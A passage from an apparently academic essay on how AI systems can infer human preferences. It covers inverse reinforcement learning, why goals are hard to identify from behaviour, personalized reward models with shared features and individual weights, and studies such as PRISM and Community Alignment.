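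More observations are of limited help, because behaviour contains too little information. If someone faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, ten probabilities describe their behaviour completely, but Rawat and Rust count 211 numbers in the person's rewards, beliefs and attitude to the future. Economists usually get around this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. In the shop example, that would mean assuming the man knew what was in the can.

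Researchers can also do the reverse and infer people's beliefs from their actions by assuming what they want. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so one study cited by Rawat and Rust used their serves to estimate how they thought each serve affected their chances. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) infers people's beliefs from their choices between two options in laboratory experiments. It shows that this is possible in theory if the experiments cover a wide enough range of starting odds, but in practice someone who reasons correctly and chooses noisily can be hard to identify.

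Knowing someone's goal may still not be enough to predict what they will do in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for AI systems. In its example, a medical AI knows exactly how two treatments affect its present patients, and then has to treat people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit everything observed so far, but a different treatment is better under each. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's preference for one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. People are likely to be at least as hard to predict, since they often misjudge the effects of their actions even in familiar circumstances.

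### The same behaviour from different goals

Even an observer who knew all of Jack's beliefs might not know why he smokes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and weaknesses. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would add nothing.

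They prove that any reward function at all is compatible with this behaviour. The proof takes one line, since for any reward function we can define a planner that produces the person's actual behaviour whatever the person wants. Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by choosing the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Among the simplest explanations of Jack are these:

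- Jack wants nothing, and his planner just produces the things he does.
- Jack is perfectly rational, and what he wants at each moment is to do exactly what he is doing.
- Jack always does what he most wants to avoid.

Each of these explanations is little longer than a description of his behaviour. The sensible explanation, that he wants to be healthy, enjoys smoking and is bad at resisting it, has to include much more detail about how and when his resolve fails. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be longer, though they argue this only informally. They do show that reversing all of Jack's goals, and his planner to match, adds hardly any length to an explanation, and a system that acted on the reversed version would work against everything he cares about.

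If the system assumes nothing about the planner, then for any choice it makes, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst one available. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone.

When Armstrong posted an informal version of the argument on LessWrong, some readers thought such assumptions would be easy to find. One said he had used a knife to make a sandwich that morning instead of stabbing himself, which seemed enough to rule out the reversed goals. Armstrong answered that a huge number of reward functions would remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them would amount to writing the right one by hand. Another reader proposed requiring that people be much better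 than chance at getting what they want. The reply was that if human actions were making the future worse in ways nobody yet understood, a system with this rule might infer that people wanted the worse future.

The readers have a point, because the theorem shows that assumptions are necessary but doesn't show that good ones are scarce. Harsanyi's claim about shared basic desires could serve as one. A system that assumes Jack wants both health and pleasure can reject the absurd explanations that he wants nothing or hates everything he does. Two plausible explanations of his smoking remain. He may rank pleasure above health, or he may rank health above pleasure and fail to act on that ranking. The assumption doesn't settle which is right, since both explanations involve the same two desires.

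Researchers could also learn how people turn goals into behaviour by studying cases in which the goals are known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses. They could give people set tasks and see what mistakes they make. But researchers may learn little about Jack's mistakes with cigarettes from his mistakes in a maze.

Some biases are impossible to detect from choices alone. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly picks one of several options, learns from how each turns out, and may perceive the results wrongly. Suppose Ben is trying out cafés and remembers half of his bad meals as good. A café whose meals are good 40 percent of the time will seem to him to be good 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 percent of the time. He will choose exactly as someone with an accurate memory would if every café really were as good as it seems to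 Ben. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't do better than guessing whether the user has the bias, however long they watch. Knowing how good the meals really were would help, but a system often knows what someone chose without knowing how it turned out.

Confirmation bias is easier to detect. Ben has this bias if he ignores a bad meal more readily the more he expected a good one, and it can keep him going to an inferior café forever. An observer can detect it by arranging a series of bad meals, because an unbiased customer will leave and Ben will keep coming back. It is not yet known whether an observer could detect it just by watching. The test does not work for every fixed bias like the one in the previous example, and it requires giving people bad results on purpose, which few users would welcome from an assistant.

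### Inferring one value from another

de Font-Reaulx is less worried about ambiguous choices than about all the things people care about and never get to choose. Statistical methods can fill some of the gaps. Spotify can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band because it has data on many similar listeners. This won't work for an unprecedented disaster, since there is nothing similar in the data.

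His solution is to use some of a person's values as evidence of others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens health and other things that the cousin surely cares about. Most of what we value, he argues, we value at least partly for its effects on something more basic. He proposes this formula for the value of an outcome *o*:

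*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over the other outcomes *x* that *o* affects.

The term *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. Impact is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of *x*, according to the person's own beliefs:

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*)*P*(*x* | *o*) + *V*(not *x*)*P*(not *x* | *o*)] − [*V*(*x*)*P*(*x* | not *o*) + *V*(not *x*)*P*(not *x* | not *o*)].

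His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she believes the vaccine cuts her chance of catching it from 0.20 to 0.05. The impact of being vaccinated is

(−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.20) = 15.

If being vaccinated has no value in itself, it is therefore worth 15. If she believes that the vaccine cuts her chance of flu only to 0.19, it is worth 1. If she also dislikes the injection itself, at −5, the totals become 10 and −4. She then has the injection if she holds the first belief but not if she holds the second, even though she dislikes the flu just as much in both cases.

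The formula also applies to situations nobody has faced. Suppose a new virus appears, about twice as unpleasant as the flu, and a company invents an air filter that cuts Miriam's chance of catching it from 0.10 to 0.04. The filter is worth 200 × 0.06 = 12 to her, or 9 if its hum disturbs her sleep, which subtracts 3. Her past purchases would be little help here, because she has never bought anything like the filter. Sotala's aeroplane example showed the same advantage of basic desires, and the formula adds a way to quantify it.

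If the −100 for flu already includes −30 for missing a week's work, a system that also lists missed work as a separate effect of not being vaccinated will count it twice in the sum. To avoid this, it has to track which values are derived from which.

It also has to know what Miriam believes. Suppose she declines the vaccine. If the system assumes that she expects it to cut her risk by 15 percentage points, it will infer that the flu is no worse for her than about −33, since 33 × 0.15 is roughly the 5 that the injection costs her. If she actually expects a cut of one point, her refusal shows only that the flu is no worse than −500. The wrong assumption makes her look almost indifferent to illness, and the system will then undervalue the air filter as well. Inferring values from one another spreads mistakes as efficiently as it spreads knowledge. (Even a system that knew she was wrong about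 the vaccine would still have to decide whether to act on her belief or on the truth.)

The formula also assumes that people reason coherently from ends to means. De Font-Reaulx points to a large body of neuroscience in which calculations of expected value explain motivation well. But the formula doesn't predict the Amsterdam office workers' switch from fruit to chocolate unless it also accounts for delay. Transmutation is another problem. Someone who took up running for his health and now loves it for its own sake may carry on after his doctor tells him to stop, and a system that derived the value of running only from the value of health would fail to predict this.

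### When means and ends look alike

In this scheme, basic desires are the values that a person doesn't derive from anything else. de Font-Reaulx complains that inverse reinforcement learning may miss them. A program that sees Miriam get vaccinated may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and never learn that she wants to avoid the flu. He blames the use of utility functions, which represent how much she values each outcome but not why. That seems only partly fair, because the *Q* in the softmax formula already includes later consequences as well as immediate reward, and he grants that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for representing them. The larger problem is that behaviour often can't show which is which. Consider two reward functions for Miriam when she believes the vaccine works well:

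| | Having the injection | Catching the flu | Total advantage of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to avoid the flu | −5 | −100 | −5 + 15 = 10 |
| She likes injections | 10 | 0 | 10 |

They predict the same behaviour, down to the softmax probabilities. Ng and two co-authors described the general pattern in 1999. Take any function *h* that assigns a number to each situation, and change the reward for action *a* in situation *s* to

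*r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (expected *h* of the next situation) − *h*(*s*),

where β is how much the person values the next period relative to the present one. This moves value between a goal and the steps that lead to it, and the person's behaviour stays the same.

Recent work confirms that this ambiguity is hard to remove. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that no amount of data on behaviour in a single environment can narrow down the reward function any further. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to problems with infinitely many situations or actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) covers games, where each player responds to the others, and aims for a reward function that leads to approximately the same behaviour instead of the exact one.

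This is good enough for a system that only has to imitate Miriam in an unchanging world. But when a new strain makes the vaccine useless, the first reward function implies that she should skip the injection, while the second implies that she should have it. A system that can't tell means from ends will go wrong in the new situations where basic desires seemed so useful.

Observing someone after their circumstances change can also solve the problem. If Miriam stops getting vaccinated once the vaccine no longer works, she evidently cared about avoiding the flu. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their reward function up to a constant. Another solution is to fix some values in advance. In a study of people reading serialised fiction online, researchers assumed that giving up on a story had a reward of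 zero and used that to work out the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but may make bad predictions. A list of basic desires could supply such assumptions, because it includes health but not injections.

Even then, the size of the rewards remains uncertain. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a change in how noisily someone chooses has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying all their rewards by a constant. If Ben cares twice as much as Ana about everything and chooses twice as noisily, they will behave identically. This doesn't affect predictions of what either will do, but the inferred rewards can't show which of them would lose more from a disappointment.

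### Stated and revealed preferences

Asking Miriam why she had the injection would be easier. People can put their reasons and beliefs into words, and millions already give AI systems written instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people communicate their preferences better through written instructions or by letting the system see their choices.

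Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267. Each participant first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. The AI's choices could determine their bonus, so they had good reason to write useful instructions. They then chose between the lotteries in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare their choices with the AI's. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, different information about each participant and measured how many of the new choices it predicted.

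| Information about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions the AI wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The difference between 74 and 71 percent is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. It looks larger against the AI's 65 percent with no information, because the choices added nine points and the instructions added six. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, if they came from harder pairs than those in the table. A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices predicted 75 percent correctly, so the AI probably missed little that the choices could reveal.

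The instructions the AI wrote did almost as well as the choices, so words can convey this information. The participants weren't very good at writing instructions. Theirs averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's, and used words like "highest" and "chance" where the AI wrote about "expected value". Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants and instructions for 28 percent, with the rest tied. People were also poor judges of which worked better for them. When they had to pick one for the AI to use, 56 percent of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance.

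Using people's choices had the greatest advantage over using their instructions when people departed from the standard theory of rational choice. For example, some people prefer a certain prize to an 80 percent chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the bigger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. No utility function makes both preferences maximize expected utility. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires *u*(small) > 0.8 *u*(big), and the second requires 0.2 *u*(big) > 0.25 *u*(small), which means *u*(small) < 0.8 *u*(big). Participants had up to four opportunities to show patterns of this type. Each one they showed lowered the AI's success by 4.1 percentage points when it used their instructions and by 2.6 when it used their choices.

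Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences are more complicated and harder to put into words. But some of the patterns might be mistakes that the people would correct on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which participants disagreed about what was rational in similar choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the patterns are mistakes, a system that learns from choices is better partly because it reproduces those mistakes.

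The study could not detect this, because it counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person chose. That is reasonable for small lotteries, but in Jack's case it would favour his shopping over his stated wish to quit. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that someone's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices differ, for instance because they give too much weight to the present.

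AI models already have to deal with such conflicts. When Ellis and Huang gave models both kinds of information and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. If Jack gave an assistant his shopping history and told it he wanted to quit smoking, whether it offered him cigarettes might depend on which company built it.

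## Separating shared desires from individual priorities in human feedback

An assistant that serves Jack has mostly learned from other people's ratings, and the usual reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who asks. If Harsanyi is right that people share basic desires but differ in their priorities, a system could instead learn the desires from everyone's choices and the priorities from each person's own.

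### One set of features, many sets of weights

Most reward models assume that each answer has a score *r*, and that the chance of someone preferring answer *y* to answer *z* is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, the softmax formula for two options with σ set to one. Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 percent.

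A system that can't tell users apart works badly when they disagree. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a subjective question on which 51 percent of users prefer one answer and 49 percent the other. The system may always give the first answer, which disappoints 49 percent of users every time, or alternate between the two, which disappoints everyone about half the time. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), if one user prefers formal answers and another casual ones, training a reward model on both users' preferences gives the two kinds of answer nearly the same score, which fits neither user.

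The alternative is to give each person *i* a separate score for an answer:

*r*<sub>i</sub>(*y*) = *w*<sub>i1</sub> *f*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) + *w*<sub>i2</sub> *f*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) + …

Everyone shares the same features *f*, but each person has their own weights *w*<sub>i</sub>. Barreto and colleagues proposed this at about the same time as two papers from 2025, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues) and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues). Ana's totals for her job offers had this form, with work and family as the features and 0.7 and 0.3 as her weights. If a chatbot suggested jobs A and B, the model would predict a 79 percent chance that Ana prefers A and a 9 percent chance that Ben does. A model without personal weights, trained on equal numbers of people like Ana and people like Ben, would predict 44 percent for both.

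The formula is more general than Harsanyi's claim because it allows any weights, including negative ones. If everyone wants health, each person's weight on health may be small but should not be negative. Yet the formula would also fit a population in which half the people wanted health and half wanted illness. It is also stricter than Harsanyi's claim because it assumes that an option has the same score on each feature for everyone. Ben's love of plants, which made a nursery job better work for him than for Ana, would need its own feature. A model may therefore need many more features than there are basic desires.

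### Learning the features, then a new person's weights

Fitting the model means finding the features and weights that make the recorded choices most probable. A neural network computes the features from the text, so the model can also score answers that nobody has rated. The search is difficult because both the features and the weights are unknown at the start, and the formula multiplies them together. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it often ended in poor solutions. To get a better starting point, they arrange the choices in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. They then find a few patterns whose weighted sums roughly reproduce the table. From there, they adjust the features and weights together, with a penalty for large weights.

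Separating shared desires from individual priorities requires a record of who made each choice. Suppose half the raters prefer detailed answers to brief ones, and half prefer warm answers to formal ones. The raters who like detail may be the same ones who like warmth, or they may be the other half, and the totals would be identical. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, cite proofs that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same totals. Instead of trying to recover each person's preferences, they train a small set of reward functions that disagree in the same proportions as the raters. This preserves the disagreement, but a developer can't use it to learn what a particular rater prioritizes.

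Once the program has learned the features, it can hold them fixed and estimate only a new user's weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression, so the estimation can't get stuck in a poor solution. Suppose again that the features are work and family, that Ana's weights must add up to one, and that *w* is her weight on work. She chooses job A, which has four points more than B for work and five fewer for family, so A's lead is 4*w* − 5(1 − *w*) = 9*w* − 5. This choice becomes more probable as *w* increases, so the estimate from this choice alone would be *w* = 1. Next she turns down a job that has one point more than its rival for work and five fewer for family. Its lead is 6*w* − 5, so her refusal is more probable when *w* is small. The two choices together are most probable when *w* is 0.70.

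That happens to be right, but weights of 0.5 and 0.9 fit the two choices more than half as well, so the system should keep asking. It can save Ana time by asking about the pairs for which its prediction is least certain. With this method, Shenfeld and colleagues needed 15 answers from a new user to do as well as they did with over 40 answers about random pairs.

Learning the shared features takes many people. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. With *m* raters who each make *n* comparisons, the main part of the limit is proportional to

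√((*W*/*n* + *B*)/*m*).

*W* is how much the model's error varies between one person's comparisons, and *B* is how much its average error varies between people. If *W* and *B* are both 1, a hundred comparisons from each of ten people give √0.101, or about 0.32. One comparison from each of a thousand people gives √0.002, or about 0.04. More questions to the same ten people would hardly help, because *n* does nothing to reduce *B*. (A single comparison says very little about a person's weights, though, so a developer who wants those too has to compromise.)

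### How well the models predict

Bose and colleagues compared their model with one common model on three datasets. The table shows how often each model predicted the choices of people who had not taken part in training.

| Dataset | New users | Answers from each | One common model | Shared features, personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse version | 1,000, simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
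| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PRISM, from 2024, is the most interesting of these because its users were real and varied. It has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The ten-point gain on PRISM is large. It is also surprising, because four choices between two answers have only sixteen possible outcomes, and 50 answers from each Reddit rater brought a gain of only 2.4 points. Perhaps people in PRISM disagree in only a few simple ways, or perhaps some of the gain comes from a better way of training the features rather than from personal weights. Giving every new user the average weights would be a good test of the second explanation. Two earlier methods of personalisation scored 58.2 and 59.0 percent on the same new users, lower than the common model.

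Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters, so they knew each rater's true preferences. They defined 13 features of a text, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each rater liked or disliked each one. Their model was not given these features and had to learn its own from the raters' choices. It predicted about 70 percent of a new rater's choices after 10 answers, and 30 answers were enough for it to adapt well. They also took a model trained without distinguishing raters and adjusted only its last layer to each new rater, but this did not improve its predictions. Training on everyone's average apparently discards the features on which people differ. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same 10 answers as examples, did no better than chance, though those models are now old and a preference about adverbs is an unusual thing to infer.

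Shenfeld and colleagues tested their model on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers so that the system could learn how much weight they gave each feature, and then compared 15 personalized answers with GPT-4o's usual ones. They preferred the personalized answers 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent. The features were learned from language models simulating 84 users with different tastes, so features learned from simulated users were still useful for personalizing answers to real people.

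In another test, Shenfeld and colleagues compared this approach with instructions that PRISM's participants had written for a chatbot. Answers that followed the instructions beat the unpersonalised ones 62 percent of the time, while answers that used weights learned from five choices won 77 percent. This agrees with Ellis and Huang's finding that choices convey preferences somewhat better than written instructions do, but it is weaker evidence because language models supplied the choices and judged the results.

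### Features that fit equally well

A model that predicts all of Ana's choices may still give a misleading description of what she wants. For example, a model might score options on two features, work and family, with weights of (0.7, 0.3) for Ana and (0.3, 0.7) for Ben. If we replace those features with "work plus family" and "family alone", weights of (0.7, −0.4) for Ana and (0.3, 0.4) for Ben produce exactly the same scores. But Ana's weight on "family alone" is now negative, which wrongly suggests that she dislikes time with family.

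| Job | Work, family | Work + family, family | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 3 | 11, 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 4, 8 | 12, 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| C | 3, 2 | 5, 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

For job A, Ana's total is 0.7 × 11 − 0.4 × 3 = 6.5, the same as before. Totals stay the same for any job and any person, because weights of (*a*, *b*) on the old features are equivalent to weights of (*a*, *b* − *a*) on the new ones. So nobody's choices could be evidence for one description over the other, even though Ana seems to dislike family life in the second.

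Ana's weight of −0.4 correctly measures how she values giving up a point for work to gain one for family. If work plus family stays the same, a job can gain a point for family only by losing one for work. Ana would gain 0.3 and lose 0.7 from that exchange, a net change of −0.4. A developer who saw the weight labeled "family" could easily mistake it for how she values her family.

The developer might then decide that nobody really dislikes family life and set the negative weight to zero. Job A would score 0.7 × 11 = 7.7 for Ana and job B would score 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so the system would wrongly recommend job B. The developer would have introduced this error by misinterpreting the negative weight in a model that predicted perfectly.

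Shenfeld and colleagues state the general rule. If the matrix Λ contains everyone's weights and Φ contains the features of every option, then for any invertible matrix *R*,

Λ<sup>T</sup>Φ = (Λ<sup>T</sup>*R*<sup>−1</sup>)(*R*Φ).

One can therefore mix the features in infinitely many ways and adjust the weights to compensate. The penalty on large weights discourages some of these mixtures, but it can't single out one, because rotating the features doesn't change the size of the weights.

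Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. This is closer to Harsanyi's claim and rules out Ana's −0.4, but it still allows features that aren't desires. Suppose the first feature is 0.7 × work + 0.3 × family and the second is 0.3 × work + 0.7 × family. Ana's weights are now (1, 0), Ben's are (0, 1), and every total is again the same. These features describe two types of person. Adding someone who gave work a weight of 0.9 to the data would exclude this pair of features, because that person would need weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on them. But nothing will exclude the pair if everyone in the data falls between Ana and Ben.

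The number of features in a model doesn't measure how many basic desires people have. The simulation by Barreto and colleagues had 13 real features, but the model worked well with 32 or 128 learned ones. On PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit in using more than six features when they had 40 answers from each user. If a later model did best with twelve, that wouldn't be evidence for Harsanyi's list of twelve basic desires.

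### Evidence that could fix the features

Observing more choices won't help, since both descriptions of Ana predict the same ones. We need evidence about the features themselves, which Ana could provide by saying that she took job A for the work and in spite of the hours away from home. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) tested this kind of question with simulated users who compared mushrooms that varied in six features, including colour, height and smell. A program that also learned the users' preferences about individual features inferred their rewards more accurately from fewer examples, particularly when only one of the six mattered.

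People are less reliable about their own reasons than simulated users, who always know why they prefer a mushroom. But even an incomplete stated reason can show that "family" is a poor name for something Ana gives a weight of −0.4.

Developers can also measure some features separately from anyone's preferences. They could count the hours a job leaves for family, or ask people who haven't seen Ana's choices to rate how interesting the work is. Barreto and colleagues point out that hand-made features are easy to add for agreed qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. Psychological surveys could suggest others, though someone would first have to work out how much a paragraph of text helps meet a need such as autonomy.

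A third approach is to assume that any two options differ in only a few features. If many pairs of jobs differ only in family life, work and family are the simpler features, because only one of them changes in each such pair, while both features in the other description would change. But if most employers offered better work in return for longer hours, jobs would trade work against family point for point. Work plus family would then stay constant, and the description that made Ana look hostile to her family would be the simpler one. The features this approach finds therefore depend on how the options vary as well as on what people want.

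### What the features turn out to be

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use the third approach to find features that people can understand. For each pair of answers, they represent the meaning of each answer as a long list of numbers and subtract one list from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct this difference from about four of 32 features. For each feature, a language model describes how the answers differ in pairs where the feature's value is high. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if it predicts the feature's values on new pairs. They then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

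They applied the method to seven datasets. Below are some of the features that made a difference, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
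| PRISM | Gives definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes and encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Community Alignment | Prefers practical steps to advice about one's attitude | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainable options | −34 |

These features capture much of what is predictable about the choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.672 on average, against 0.766 for an uninterpretable reward model. They are also related to the reasons people give. Some raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features active in that pair, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

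Hardly any of these preferences is a basic desire. Nobody wants headings and bold type for their own sake, and people presumably like them because they make an answer easier to use. Other methods give similar results. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a model with 50 features to HH-RLHF, a widely used set of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, and gave the largest positive weights to educational content and to clear, distinct sections. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports one feature for structured analysis and another for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Educational content is at least close to Harsanyi's desire for knowledge, and respect for privacy may be close to his desire to act morally. The rest are mostly means to ends that the data don't identify.

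Movva and colleagues warn that their features may not cause people's choices. The −34 for sustainability, for example, is easy to misread. Like Ana's −0.4, it may reflect a trade-off rather than indifference to the environment. The Community Alignment dataset offers people four answers that represent different values, so someone planning a holiday may have to give up a cheap suggestion or a luxurious one to get the sustainable one.

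Movva and colleagues used a few examples from each rater in Community Alignment to learn individual weights, which improved their predictions. Because the features are readable, a developer can choose which weights to personalise. Ben could get paragraphs instead of bullet points, for example, without also getting only the political opinions he already agrees with.

### Feedback from several countries

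The 27,172 comparisons in PRISM come from many countries, but 99 percent are in English, and typically only one person judged each prompt. If Ana asks about abortion and Ben asks about cooking, a difference between their choices may come from the topics rather than their priorities. For this reason, Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't use PRISM's own judgements for their table of people and pairs, so they had language models fill it in.

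Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset partly to fill these gaps (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, two thirds of them in languages other than English. The median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Raters wrote down a reason for 44 percent of the comparisons.

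Before collecting that data, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey that bears more directly on Harsanyi's claim. They wrote answers to 60 everyday requests, varying the answers along two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One dimension contrasts traditional and religious values with secular ones, and the other contrasts economic and physical security with individual autonomy, two of Harsanyi's basic desires. YouGov, a polling company, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. It showed each person 20 of the requests and asked which answer they preferred.

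Most people were near the middle on both dimensions, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations. As in the psychological surveys, people differed widely within countries. This variation fits Harsanyi's view of priorities, but it doesn't show that people have the same desires. Someone who always picks the answer about security may want autonomy too but rank it lower, or may not want it at all.

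Language models varied much less than people. When Zhang and colleagues gave the requests to 21 models, nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and autonomy. Only 41 percent of people's scores fell in the range the models covered. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, 60 to 80 percent of the sets included no traditional answer, or none that favoured security.

Developers usually use language models to generate the answers that people compare. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, people's choices can't reveal this difference, because the same choices would fit any weight a person gives to faith.

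To test how much damage this does, they had a language model choose between answers to PRISM's prompts according to one value at a time, then tried to train other models on its choices. With the original answers, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value hardly more often than before. When the answers instead came from a single model asked for "four responses that represent diverse values", the trained models beat the untrained ones about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Community Alignment uses these more varied answers, which may be why Movva and colleagues found more features about content and values there, and more about tone and refusal in PRISM.

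### Whether ratings of answers reach basic desires

The survey shows that chatbot answers written to reveal people's priorities between security and autonomy can do so. Even then, the rater is judging a text. Suppose Ana compares two answers about a job offer and prefers the one that tells her to accept, perhaps because of its reasoning, confidence or layout. She will find out whether the job suits her and how it affects her evenings at home months later, when nobody is collecting ratings.

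A conversation can satisfy some of the desires on Harsanyi's list. An answer may give someone knowledge or amusement, and perhaps a kind of company. It can't give them children, good health or a career, though it can make these easier or harder to get. So for most of the list, a rating measures how good the advice looks to the person at the time. That depends on what the person believes about the means, as Miriam's decision about the vaccine did. Even the desire for knowledge is hard to see in the readable features, partly because Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions.

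Behaviour that has consequences for the person might be better evidence. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning to study altruism in an online virtual world where players made decisions in real time. AI agents learned a separate reward function for each cultural group they observed. An agent that learned from a group's average behaviour showed altruism that reflected the group's, including in new situations that called for it.

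Unlike a preference for bullet points, a player's decision to stop and help someone shows how they weigh their own goals against another person's. But the agents learned group averages, and the Global Preference Survey found that altruism varies more within countries than between them. An agent that learned a culture's average would treat its most generous and most selfish members alike. Personal weights would also suit this kind of data, if each player made enough decisions for a program to estimate them.

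## Correcting preferences for missing or false information

Ron, the pneumonia patient in Harsanyi's example, would probably give a high rating to a chatbot that helped him get drug B. He thinks B is the best treatment, and he won't learn otherwise until he fails to recover. A reward model trained on his ratings would favour the wrong drug, and ratings from a thousand patients who shared his belief would reinforce the error.

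Harsanyi proposes satisfying Ron's informed preference, which is for drug A, the one he needs. This works very well for Ron but less well for people who are choosing a career, or who know the facts and still can't stop smoking.

### From a desire and the facts to a preference

Suppose recovering is worth 100 points to Ron and staying ill is worth 0. He believes that A has a 50 percent chance of curing him and B a 90 percent chance, so he values A at 50 and B at 90. In fact, A has a 90 percent chance and B only 10 percent. If we keep Ron's desire and correct his beliefs, A is worth 90 and B is worth 10. We don't need to know how badly he wants to recover, because A is the better choice as long as he wants to recover at all.

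Ron might also have the option of drug C, which has an 85 percent chance of curing him and, unlike A, doesn't put his hearing at risk. If that risk lowers A's score for Ron by 2 points, A scores 88 and C scores 85. If he plays the violin and the risk lowers A's score by 20, A scores only 70. Even if his doctor knows every fact about the drugs and knows that Ron wants both to recover and to keep his hearing, the doctor can't work out his informed preference without learning his priorities.

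Harsanyi suggests two ways to find out someone's informed preferences. One is to reason from the person's actual preferences. Harsanyi thinks we can fairly safely assume that Ron would prefer option A to option B if he knew that A had important advantages over B by his own standards and no significant disadvantages.

This method can pick A over B, but it can't choose between A and C, and most choices between jobs or homes are more like the second case. It also fails if the observer has missed one of the person's reasons. For example, Ron might avoid A because it once gave him a dangerous rash. A system with no record of the rash would find only advantages in A and infer that he was confused.

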